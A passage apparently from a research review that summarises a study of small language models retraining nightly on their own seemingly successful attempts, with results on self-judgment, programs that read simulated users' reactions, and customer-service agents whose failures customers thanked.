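Most of these studies measured improvement after one round of training or a short trial. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language models for between two weeks and a year. The models worked during the day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. The users were simulated, and many stayed polite when a model failed.

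Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate program that decided from the user's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. One version counted polite thanks as success, and three of the five models that relied on it collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and if not, the model learned nothing from that attempt. With this version, four of five models stayed for two weeks close to the level of models trained on the true outcomes.

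By day 60 they had declined to the level of the models that judged themselves, although their lessons were still almost free of failures. Clear verdicts were rare, so they had few lessons, and Kongsilp suspects that lessons covering only some of the necessary skills may also have narrowed what they could do. Across 97 two-week runs in a simulated shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to perform worse at the end (a rank correlation of −0.81).

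In a second environment, the agents worked in customer service, and customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose for the agents to learn from were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Interpreting the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers did not know that the agent had failed.
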